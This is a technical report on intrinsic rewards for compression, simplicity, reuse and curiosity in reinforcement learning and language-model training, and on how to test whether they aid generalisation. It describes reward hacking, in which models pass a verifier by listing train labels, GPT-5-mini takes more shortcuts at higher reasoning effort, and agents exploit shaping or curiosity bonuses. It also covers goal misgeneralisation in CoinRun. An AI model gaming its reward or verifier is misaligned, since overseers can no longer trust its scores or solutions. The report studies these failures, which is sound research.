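# Intrinsic rewards for compression, simplification, reuse and composition, and whether they make policies generalise better

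## What an intrinsic reward is and what would show that it helps

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The agent picks each action using a rule called its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. When a language model works on a mathematics problem, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the network that assigns a probability to every possible token.

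Reasoning agents usually earn their reward only by solving the task. An intrinsic reward is based instead on the agent's own learning, its predictions, or the form of its solutions. Researchers have proposed intrinsic rewards for compressing data, keeping solutions simple, reusing parts and composing known steps, partly in the hope that the resulting policies will do better on new problems. Experiments are needed to show whether they do, and whether a plain penalty on length would have worked as well, but these experiments are easy to get wrong.

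### What success-only reward leaves open

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) includes a small puzzle about two trains. Train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to write a logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. A program applies the rule to both trains and returns 1 if every label is correct and 0 otherwise. This score for solving the task is the task reward. It is also a verifiable reward, because a program can check the answer. In mathematics, the check is usually a comparison of final answers. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the answer extracted from the model's text matches the reference and 0 if not. For code, unit tests serve as the check.

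Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns these payments into training. For each problem it samples a group of G attempts and gives attempt i, with reward r_i, an advantage. In the form that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The update makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the train puzzle. The first gives the rule "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The second just lists the labels (train 0 east, train 1 west). The third uses blue cars instead, and the fourth breaks off without a rule. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The red-car rule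 and the list get the same advantage, though only the rule can be applied to a third train.

So the reward does not determine whether the model learns the rule or the list of names, and Helff and colleagues found that it can easily learn the list. They trained two identical models with the same pipeline except for the verifier. One verifier checked the labels on the trains as given. The other first renamed all trains and cars, which leaves a real rule intact but breaks a list of names. Midway through training with the plain verifier, the model's reward began to exceed what its answers would have earned after renaming, and the gap kept widening. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Finished models also took such shortcuts. When the researchers raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84. All of this evidence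 comes from one family of train puzzles, and success-only reward does not always lead to shortcuts. On geometry tasks, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on verifiable reward tended to produce intermediate computations that the final answer used.

The list of labels is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without the improvement that the reward's designers wanted. In this experiment, a stricter task reward fixed the problem, not an intrinsic reward. A stricter check is probably the better choice where one exists, but often there isn't one. For example, any proof checker accepts two valid proofs of the same theorem equally, even if one is three times as long as the other. If there is a reason to prefer one of them, that preference has to enter training some other way.

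### Where the idea comes from

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces the term "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Psychologists use the term for behaviour that an animal or person does for its own sake. Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and their collaborators applied it in reinforcement learning in 2004, using "intrinsic reward" for rewards that produce analogous behaviour in an artificial agent.

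*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) illustrates the mechanism with an agent in a simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. Whenever the light or the sound changed, the agent received a constant multiplied by one minus the probability that its own model had given to that event, so more surprising changes produced more reward. As the agent practised causing a change, its predictions improved, the reward shrank, and it moved on to something else, keeping the skill. Task reward came only when the monkey cried out, which took 14 steps in the right order. Averaged over 100 repetitions, agents with both rewards learned to make the monkey cry out much more easily than agents with task reward alone. But the agents learned the skills in the same room as the final task, so the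 result shows how fast they learned and is little evidence about how they would do in new situations.

Singh and colleagues later concluded that no computational feature sharply separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. In this report, we therefore call a reward intrinsic if it measures the agent's learning, predictions or solutions, and not whether the task succeeded.

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes several ways such a measure can enter training. It can replace the task reward, but then the agent trains with no outside judgement of its answers, and nothing ties the policy to correct ones. More commonly, it is added to the task reward in a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext, where r_int is the intrinsic reward, r_ext is the task reward, and the designer picks the weights α and β. The agent can then give up correctness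 to earn more intrinsic reward. The measure can also select which goals or problems the agent practises on, leaving the reward for each attempt unchanged. This avoids rewarding the agent for giving up correctness, but a bad measure can keep it away from problems it needs.

The candidate properties are compression, simplification, reuse and composition. The agent receives a compression reward when it finds a way to write its data in fewer bits (a smaller description length). A simplification reward is larger for a solution or policy that uses fewer steps, fewer tokens or less information. The agent receives a reuse reward when a solution includes a part that already worked in another solution, and a composition reward when it joins steps it already knows into a solution that none of those steps provides alone.

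### How an added reward changes what is best

The simplest simplicity reward is a penalty on length. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and a full-length attempt at a hard problem succeeds with probability 0.3 and incurs a length penalty of 0.5. If the penalty applies to every attempt, trying earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average, while giving up immediately earns 0, so the best policy is to give up. A gated penalty avoids this by applying only to successful attempts, or only to problems that the agent already solves reliably. If only successful attempts are penalised, trying earns 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 on average, so the agent has a reason to try.

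The gate does not remove the whole distortion, though. Add another option, a short attempt that succeeds with probability 0.2 and costs 0.1:

| What the agent does | Task reward alone | Penalty on every attempt | Penalty on successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a short attempt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Makes a full-length attempt | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.15 |

Under the gated penalty, the short attempt now scores higher, so the agent solves 20% of such problems when it could have solved 30%. The full-length attempt would still score higher if the gate removed the penalty entirely on problems the agent doesn't solve reliably.

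Shrinking the penalty works in this example. At a tenth of the original penalty, the full-length attempt comes first in every column. But *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) warns that reducing the weight of an intrinsic reward carries no general guarantee of preserving the best policies, and may also remove the reward's benefit. With GRPO, reducing the weight can also have almost no effect. Suppose all attempts in a group succeed and each earns 1 − w·L, where L is its length and w the weight. Each attempt's difference from the mean is proportional to w, and so is the standard deviation, so w cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. The push towards brevity is then equally strong at w = 0.5 and at w = 0.001, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations often add to the denominator.

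Which added rewards are safe, then? Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard answer. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ, the discount factor, is the number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This is potential-based shaping. Every policy that was best before the addition is best after it, and the other way round. The condition is also necessary in the following sense: any other added reward can make a worse policy come out on top, unless one assumes something more about the environment.

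Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the point with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer who wants faster learning adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns 1 per round trip, which adds up to more than reaching the goal. The slides quote a case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, the agent gets 3 for advancing and loses 3 for retreating, so a round trip loses 2 overall, as it did before the bonus was added.

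The reason is that nearly all the shaping terms cancel when they are added up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that for an attempt that ends after N steps, the shaped total equals the original total plus γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). The starting state s_0 is the same whatever the agent does, so its potential cannot affect the agent's choice. The final state s_N does depend on the agent's actions, so its potential has to be zero. In the paper's example, one ending has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 1000 and 110, so the agent prefers the ending with zero reward.

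Intrinsic rewards rarely have this form already. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed a way to convert them to it. In tests in two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up learning. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that, at the last step, the conversion in effect subtracts all the intrinsic reward the agent has collected.

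Potential-based shaping suits a bonus that only has to get the agent exploring, but it can't help choose between successful solutions because it preserves the whole set of best policies. The rule and the list in the train puzzle therefore stay tied. Under GRPO, with one undiscounted total per attempt, the bonus has no effect, because it shifts every attempt in the group by the same −Φ(s_0) and subtracting the group mean removes the shift. A reward for simplicity or reuse has to change the ranking of solutions, so we lose the 1999 guarantee that the best policies stay the same and have to rely on experiments instead.

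### What a convincing test compares

An in-distribution test uses new problems of the same kind as the training problems, such as fresh train puzzles with the same number of cars and equally complex rules. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from the training problems in a stated way, such as longer trains or rules that combine two attributes when each training rule used only one. Claims that an intrinsic reward makes a policy generalise better are mostly about out-of-distribution tests. Supporting such a claim requires a run on task reward alone, a length baseline, a run with a scrambled measure, several random seeds, and a real shift between training and test problems.

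The run trained on task reward alone should start from the same model and use the same problems, amount of training and care in tuning. Test-time budgets have to match too. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that several widely cited gains from reinforcement learning shrank or vanished once the trained model and its baseline had the same number of samples, prompts and dataset versions.

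A length baseline is a run whose only extra reward term is a penalty on the number of steps or tokens. It matters because more elaborate measures often correlate with length. For example, calling a stored routine takes fewer tokens than writing it out again, so a reward for reuse is partly a reward for brevity. If the length penalty alone gives the same gain, reuse adds nothing to the explanation. The penalty needs the same gate as the measure it is compared with, or the baseline may do worse only because it taught the agent to give up.

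Scrambling the bonuses controls for a less obvious explanation, that any variation in reward would have helped. The experimenter computes the bonuses as usual, then reassigns them at random among the successful attempts. Their sizes and spread stay the same, but they no longer track the property. In GRPO, a group in which every attempt succeeds normally produces no update, because all its advantages are zero. Any bonus that varies between attempts, even a random one, restores the updates. If the scrambled run does as well as the real one, the property did not cause the improvement.

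Running several seeds is the requirement most likely to overturn a result. Tu and colleagues report that the seed and sampling settings alone can move scores on the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics contests by 3 to 5 percentage points, and they ask for at least three seeds with the spread shown. One small model, Open-RS3-1.5B, had a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 but reached 30.9% in their standardised evaluation. Testing an intrinsic reward requires repeating the whole training run, because repeated sampling from one trained model does not show how much results vary between training runs.

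The shift between training and test problems has to be real, and a new test set does not guarantee that. Tu and colleagues showed models only the first 80% of each problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still produced the right answer to 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older benchmark, but to none in AIME 2025, which suggests that its training data included MATH-500 problems. A higher score on such a benchmark may only reflect better recall. The shift should also be one where the rewarded property could plausibly help. A reward for reuse, for example, should be tested on problems that need a familiar routine in an unfamiliar setting. The test should also include some problems that need no familiar routine, where the advantage should disappear.

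## Why a simpler policy might generalise better, and when it does not

The main theoretical argument for rewarding simplicity is that there are few short rules and very many long ones. Some of the long rules will fit a thousand training tasks by accident, but a short rule that fits them all is unlikely to do so by coincidence. Learning theory turns this argument into a guarantee, though a narrower one than the argument suggests.

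### Measuring simplicity in bits

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. Suppose the train puzzle has 100 trains instead of two, and a sender has to tell a receiver which way each one goes. Both can see the trains. Listing the directions takes 1 bit per train, or 100 bits. But if the trains with a red car go east and all the others go west, the sender can transmit that rule instead, and the receiver can work out every direction from it. If the rule takes 20 bits in a language the two agreed on beforehand, the message is 80 bits shorter.

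A rule with exceptions can still save bits. If a model assigns probability p to a label, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. Suppose the rule is right for 95 of the 100 trains and the model assigns probability 0.95 to each of its predictions. Each correct prediction then takes 0.07 bits and each error takes 4.3, so the 100 labels take about 29 bits. If coin flips determine the directions, the rule carries no information about them, and the 20 bits used to send it save nothing.

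| How the 100 directions arise | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule always holds | 100 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| The rule holds for 95 trains | 100 | 20 + 29 = 49 |
| Coin flips | 100 | 20 + 100 = 120 |

This is a two-part code, which Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write as

total length = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

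where L(p) is the number of bits for the model p, and the sum is the number of bits for the labels y given the inputs x. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, trace it to papers from 1968 and 1978.

The model that MDL selects depends on the amount of data. With only two trains, the list takes 2 bits and the rule takes 20, so MDL selects the list, even though it is useless for a third train.

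### The Occam bound

Let the loss on a task be a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for failure and 0 for success. The training loss is a policy's average loss on m tasks drawn independently from some distribution, and its true loss is the expected loss on a fresh task from that distribution. Fix a code for policies in which no policy's string is the beginning of another's (a prefix-free code). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the tasks, every policy in the code satisfies

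true loss ≤ training loss + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where L is the length of that policy in bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives the bound in this form.

The proof first applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, to a single policy chosen before the tasks are drawn. The policy's training loss is below its true loss by √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)) or more with probability at most δ. To cover all policies at once, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) divides δ unevenly among them. A policy of L bits gets the share δ·2^(−L), and substituting this share for δ in the bound adds the term L ln 2 to ln(1/δ).

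The shares must not add up to more than δ, and the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* shows why they don't. If we toss a fair coin until the sequence of heads and tails spells out some policy's string, the chance of stopping at a given string of L bits is exactly 2^(−L), because no string is the beginning of another. The chances for all the strings cannot add up to more than 1.

Only the code has to be fixed before the data are seen. The bound holds for every policy in the code simultaneously, so training can use the data to search through all the policies and keep whichever fits best. Loose statements of the bound require the policy to be chosen in advance too, but in that case the L term would be unnecessary.

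Suppose there are m = 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05. For a policy chosen in advance, the largest gap is 0.04. For a 100-bit policy it is about 0.19, so one that solved every training task fails on at most 19% of new ones. For 1,000 bits the gap is about 0.59, and reducing it to 0.19 would take about 9,600 tasks. Beyond roughly 2,900 bits the gap exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. These policies are tiny, since 100 bits is about a dozen characters of plain text. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a longer policy may generalise just as well, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

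### What the bound does not cover

Both losses in the bound refer to the same distribution of tasks, so it does not cover out-of-distribution tests, which matter most here. The bound also assumes that training tasks are drawn independently, which is no longer true when an agent selects its own practice problems, as some intrinsic rewards encourage.

The bound also fails if someone chooses the code after training, because the code can then depend on the data. For example, they could define a code that gives the trained policy the one-bit name "0". The formula would then give a gap of 0.04, but this would not be a valid bound.

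A further problem for language models is that L counts the bits of the policy, not the bits of its solutions. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) sets a network's length at no more than its number of parameters times the bits per parameter. A network with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each therefore has a length of at most 112 billion bits, and training it to write shorter answers does not change that figure. So the bound does not directly support rewarding short chains of thought or short proofs.

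A large network can still have a useful bound if it compresses well, or if the code treats most of it as given. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) points out that a code that assigns short strings to likely models can keep L small, however many models are possible. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) puts the model specification into a fixed decoder and counts only the bits needed to describe what the model learned on top of it. In reinforcement learning, the analogous L would be the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the network.

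A simplicity reward might reduce that number, but this would need to be measured. The starting network must also be independent of the training tasks. If its pretraining text contained those tasks, as the MATH-500 results suggest can happen, the code already depends on the data.

Two related results also need careful interpretation. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how many trainable parameters a model needed to learn a style of reasoning. This number predicted accuracy far better than the length of the reasoning did (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.31). In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) proved a bound for dictionaries of skills, but it limits the number of bits needed to encode a fixed policy's future successes, not how often the policy will succeed.

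### Simple in which language?

One objection is that simplicity depends on the description language. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives an example of two rules with the same training error, one of which has a much shorter description. The bound favours the shorter one. But in a language that describes that same rule with a string of length 100,000 and the other with a string of length 3, the bound favours the other, even though the rules themselves are unchanged.

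The book argues that no rule is inherently better at generalising than another. Choosing a language before seeing the data is a weak bet spread over many rules. Any language gives a valid bound as long as it is chosen first.

We think this reply is right, but a valid bound is still useless if the language gives long strings to the policies that work. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that the guarantees are relative to a chosen class of models, so prior knowledge limits how far the theory can support a preference for simplicity. Experiments also suggest that the right preference varies by task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) altered the activation function, the small non-linear function inside each unit of a network, and found tasks on which the usual choice's preference for simple functions was not the best one.

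Kolmogorov complexity is one attempt to avoid the choice of language. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object on a universal computer. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most the size of a translator between the two languages, however large the object. That size hardly matters for very long objects, but it matters a great deal for the numbers above. A translator of 1,000 bits (only 125 bytes) could raise the gap for the 100-bit policy from 0.19 to 0.62.

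For an intrinsic reward, the language is the unit the designer measures in, such as tokens or calls to stored routines. The designer should choose it before seeing any test results, because trying five measures and keeping the one that does best on the test problems amounts to choosing the language after the fact.

### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Even if everyone agrees on the language, the shortest rule that fits the training tasks may not be the one the designer wanted. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with graphs. In each positive training example, two marked nodes sit exactly opposite each other on a cycle, and in each negative example they lie on two separate cycles. The rule "the nodes are connected" fits all the examples and is simpler than the intended rule, which also has to check the distance. Unlike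 the list of two trains, this simpler rule would still fit however many more graphs of the same kind were added.

The best-known case in reinforcement learning comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but acts as if it had a different goal.

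The agent might have learned to go to the end wall rather than to move right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or because they provide more frequent feedback. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether simplicity caused the failure. It also had no explicit reward for simplicity. In another of their tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't obvious that colour is simpler than shape in any language chosen in advance.

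More varied training did help. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

The two-part code suggests why so few exceptions might be enough. Suppose "move right" is 10 bits shorter than "go to the coin". If both rules fit every level, MDL selects "move right" regardless of the number of levels. If "move right" fails on 2% of levels, coding the exceptions takes about 0.14 bits per level on average, so after about 71 levels the longer rule gives the shorter total. The 10-bit figure is invented, and CoinRun agents don't minimise description length, but the calculation shows how even rare exceptions can eventually take more bits to code than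 the shorter rule saves.

Designers can also make rare exceptions count for more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains policies to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have got. This means a policy cannot make up for failures on rare levels with successes on common ones. In the experiments, this made goal misgeneralisation less frequent, though it still sometimes occurred.

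### Does pressure towards simplicity make this worse?

Later work suggests that whether a simpler policy generalises better depends on whether the misleading cue is simple or complex. Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's shape was a reliable cue and its colour was a simpler but unreliable one. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and switched to shape as the data grew.

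In another set, the unreliable cue was a watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns, which a network had to memorise before it could use them. The order was reversed here, and networks relied on shape at moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more data. The researchers estimated each cue's description length from how quickly networks learned it, then used these estimates to predict the data size at which each switch would happen. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976.

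Their formula also suggests what an explicit simplicity reward might do. The idealised learner minimises L(p) + N·D(p), where N is the number of examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example caused by imperfect predictions. Multiplying the weight on L(p) by λ gives λ·L(p) + N·D(p), which ranks the models exactly as L(p) + (N/λ)·D(p) does. So doubling the weight on L(p) has the same effect as halving the data. A simplicity reward should therefore make the learner less likely to rely on watermarks and more likely to rely on colour.

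Yang and colleagues tested a different remedy, restricting what the model can read. They trained two networks with the same six-layer design to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One read the full record of the computation so far, and the other read only the current subproblem. On records within the training length limit, both got at least 99.6% of answers right. On records 1.5 to 2 times that limit, the network that read everything fell to 14.2%, while the other stayed at 99.6%.

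They attribute this to cues in the full record that come from outside the subproblem and happen to predict the answer during training. They prove that if a rule uses the full record and fits the training data in fewer bits than any rule confined to the subproblem, it must give a wrong answer to some familiar subproblem when that subproblem appears on its own. A reward for brevity would not remove such a rule, and might favour it.

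Both experiments used supervised learning, where the network sees the correct output for every example, so they are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. A direct test would train CoinRun agents with several weights on a simplicity reward and vary the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. If the reasoning from description length also applies to reinforcement learning, agents with a heavier weight should need more of those levels before they learn to go for the coin. In the 10-bit example, multiplying the weight by ten would raise the break-even point from about 71 levels to about 710.

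## Compression progress: rewarding an agent for learning to predict

When an agent's predictions improve, it can encode its observations in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved can serve as its reward. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposed this as a general account of curiosity, drawing on work he began in 1990. The bits describe the agent's observations, not its policy, so the Occam bound gives no guarantee about how well the policy generalises. Any benefit on new tasks has to come indirectly, from a better model of the world or from more varied experience.

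### Bits saved on the same history

Alongside its policy, the agent has a model that predicts observations. Let h be everything it has observed so far, and C(h, model) the number of bits needed to encode h with a given model. When learning replaces the old model with a new one, the agent earns

r_int = C(h, old model) − C(h, new model)

C can also include the length of the model and a penalty for running time. In one of Schmidhuber's versions, halving the running time lowers C by one bit.

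Suppose the agent can watch one of three streams, each of which has produced 1,000 binary symbols. One is constant, like the view in a dark room. Another consists of coin flips, like static on a screen. The last repeats a pattern that the agent has partly learned. If the model is a network of fixed size, only the bits for the data change:

| Stream | Probability given to each actual symbol (old → new model) | Bits, old model | Bits, new model | Reward |
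|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.999 → 0.9999 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Coin flips | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Repeating pattern | 0.6 → 0.8 | 737 | 322 | 415 |

The agent earns by far the most reward from the pattern, but only briefly. Once the model gives each symbol a probability of 0.99, improving to 0.999 saves only 13 bits, so the agent earns more reward by moving on to something else.

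If the designer rewarded compression itself, the agent would choose the dark room, where 1,000 symbols take almost no bits. The same happens if the designer measures progress by scoring the old model on the history before the latest observation and the new model on the history including it. When these rewards are summed over the agent's lifetime, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving minus the length of the final encoded history, so the agent again does best by observing things that are easy to encode. Schmidhuber therefore insists on testing both models on the same data.

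With that rule, and a model of fixed size, the lifetime total is

total reward = (bits for each observation when it arrived) − (bits for the whole history under the final model)

The agent therefore gets the most reward from observations that are surprising at first and predictable in hindsight. For coin flips both terms are large and equal, and in a dark room both are close to zero. The total reward depends on the history the agent collects, so this is not potential-based shaping and can change which policy is best.

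An agent can also exploit this reward. If the designer rewards improvements but ignores setbacks, an agent whose model keeps forgetting and relearning the pattern can earn 415 bits each time. Subtracting reward when the model gets worse prevents this. A harder problem is that the agent can keep earning reward from patterns that are easy to learn but useless for the task. A screen showing a new one every minute could hold its attention indefinitely, and all its progress would be real. Schmidhuber assumes that explaining the past better helps with later tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

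In practice, measuring progress also requires running both models over the whole history, which may take many time steps. The reward then arrives long after the actions that produced it, so the agent has trouble learning which actions to repeat.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded the agent in proportion to its prediction errors. This works if errors shrink with practice, but the coin flips in the table produce the largest error, 1,000 bits, and practice will not reduce it. An agent rewarded for error would watch static forever, which is known as the noisy TV problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain it as a failure to separate uncertainty that learning can reduce from randomness that it cannot. Chentanez and colleagues rewarded their playroom agent for surprise, so a randomly flickering light could have distracted it in the same way.

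In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the expected improvement in the predictor. The agent then gets no reward in the long run for watching static, because the predictor can't learn anything from it.

Whether data counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π are effectively random for a model that predicts each digit from the few before it, although a short program generates them all. An agent with such a model would earn as little reward from π as from static, while one that could search for programs might earn a large reward.

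The noisy TV problem can also return through memorisation. A large enough network could memorise the 1,000 coin flips, shrinking its code for them to almost nothing, and the agent would appear to have saved nearly 1,000 bits on pure noise. Including the model's length in C, as the two-part code does, removes this gain, because storing the flips in the network takes about as many bits as listing them. Testing both models on new symbols from the same stream would also reveal the memorisation, but it would no longer measure compression of the agent's own history.

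### The link with information gain

A probabilistic model gives another way to measure progress. The agent assigns a probability to each possible setting θ of the model's parameters and updates these probabilities after every observation. Information gain measures how far the update moves them:

information gain = Σ new(θ) · log₂(new(θ) / old(θ))

Schmidhuber describes a reward of this kind from 1995. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, made it practical for neural networks by approximating the agent's beliefs, and added it to the task reward. They also showed how it relates to compression progress, which is the same quantity with the two beliefs exchanged:

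compression progress = Σ old(θ) · log₂(old(θ) / new(θ))

This is because an exact Bayesian update gives the shortest encoding of the history. Encoding the history with any other belief takes extra bits. For the old belief, the number of extra bits is exactly this sum, so switching to the updated belief saves that many bits.

Suppose an observation changes the agent's belief in two rules from 50% each to 90% for one and 10% for the other. The information gain is 0.53 bits and the compression progress is 0.74 bits. Both are zero if an observation doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so coin flips give no reward once the agent is sure that the coin is fair. The two measures are closely related but not interchangeable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that information gain usually leaves out the length of the model.

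### Does exploration help on new tasks?

Schmidhuber cites experiments in which curiosity rewards helped agents collect task reward faster, and the VIME experiments likewise measured whether agents could find rare rewards in their training environments. Neither result shows that the agents would do better in new environments.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) addressed that question in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that an agent that only follows the best route through its training levels learns little about the rest of each level, and it may need that knowledge in a new one. Their agent favoured actions whose value it was unsure of, measured by disagreement within an ensemble of networks. It performed strongly on unseen levels of Procgen, the collection of generated video games that includes CoinRun.

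*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) introduced ExpGen, which trains one policy only to visit many different states and an ensemble of others to earn task reward. On a new level, the agent follows the ensemble when its members agree and explores when they don't. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new levels in Heist, a game about collecting keys.

These studies are good evidence that exploration can help on new levels of the same games, but only indirect evidence for compression progress, because one method used uncertainty about value and the other used variety of states. A direct test would replace those signals with bits saved and keep everything else the same.

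*Agent-Centric Learning* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that objectives focused on the external environment can produce specialised agents that adapt poorly. This could apply to curiosity, because the total reward counts only the bits an agent saves on its own history, so knowledge that would be useful elsewhere earns nothing extra. The paper instead proposes representational empowerment, a measure of how well an agent can deliberately maintain and diversify its own knowledge structures. For example, an agent might keep two ways of representing a maze when one is enough for the current task.

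This could prepare an agent for change, but the agent could also maintain many distinct representations that are all wrong. Compression progress at least tests the model against observations, and it seems unwise to give up that check without experiments showing that the alternative transfers better.

### Predicting where progress will come from

An agent finds out how much it can compress something only after putting in the effort to learn it, so it has to forecast this when choosing what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as expected future compression progress and ask whether past progress predicts it.

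They combine the agent's current model and a new object into one string x, and consider the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. As r increases, the length of this program either stays the same or drops. Each drop reflects a regularity that takes more computation to exploit. In their analysis, the main predictor of another drop is the stagnation length, the distance since the last drop.

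The result depends on which strings the agent is likely to meet. Under a length prior, which favours short strings, the chance of another drop is roughly 2^(−g), where g is the stagnation length in bits, apart from a correction that depends on the length of x. Ten more bits of stagnation therefore make a further drop about a thousand times less likely. The same approximation holds under an algorithmic prior, which favours strings that short programs generate, but the expected further progress is multiplied by about d(d − 1)/4, where d is the number of bits between the point the search has reached and the shortest description found so far. For d = 21, the factor is 105. Under a speed prior, which also penalises slow programs, the expected further progress is almost zero.

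The theory converts bits into running times that no physical computer could reach, so the researchers also tested it on small programs. They ran every program up to a fixed size in three simple systems that can each in principle perform any computation: about 120 million tag systems (rules for rewriting strings), 34 million starting patterns for a cellular automaton called Rule 110, and 2.3 billion programs in the minimal language BF. Each program ran for up to 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last progress grew.

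This suggests that an agent choosing practice material should continue with whatever produced progress most recently. Many existing methods choose by the size of the latest improvement, which hardly matters in this theory. But the experiments contained no learning agent, so they don't show that this rule improves a policy. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a long record of discoveries to matter more in fields such as biology, where one regularity often leads to another.

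They also apply their framework to chains of thought. Here effort is the number of reasoning steps, and description length is the number of bits needed to specify the right answer given the reasoning so far. A step makes progress if it reduces the description length. A reward for language models uses almost the same measure.

### RLP: rewarding thoughts that predict real text

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, brought reinforcement learning into this stage. The model reads the beginning of a document, writes a thought, and then predicts the next token. The thought earns

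r = log p(real next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(real next token | text so far)

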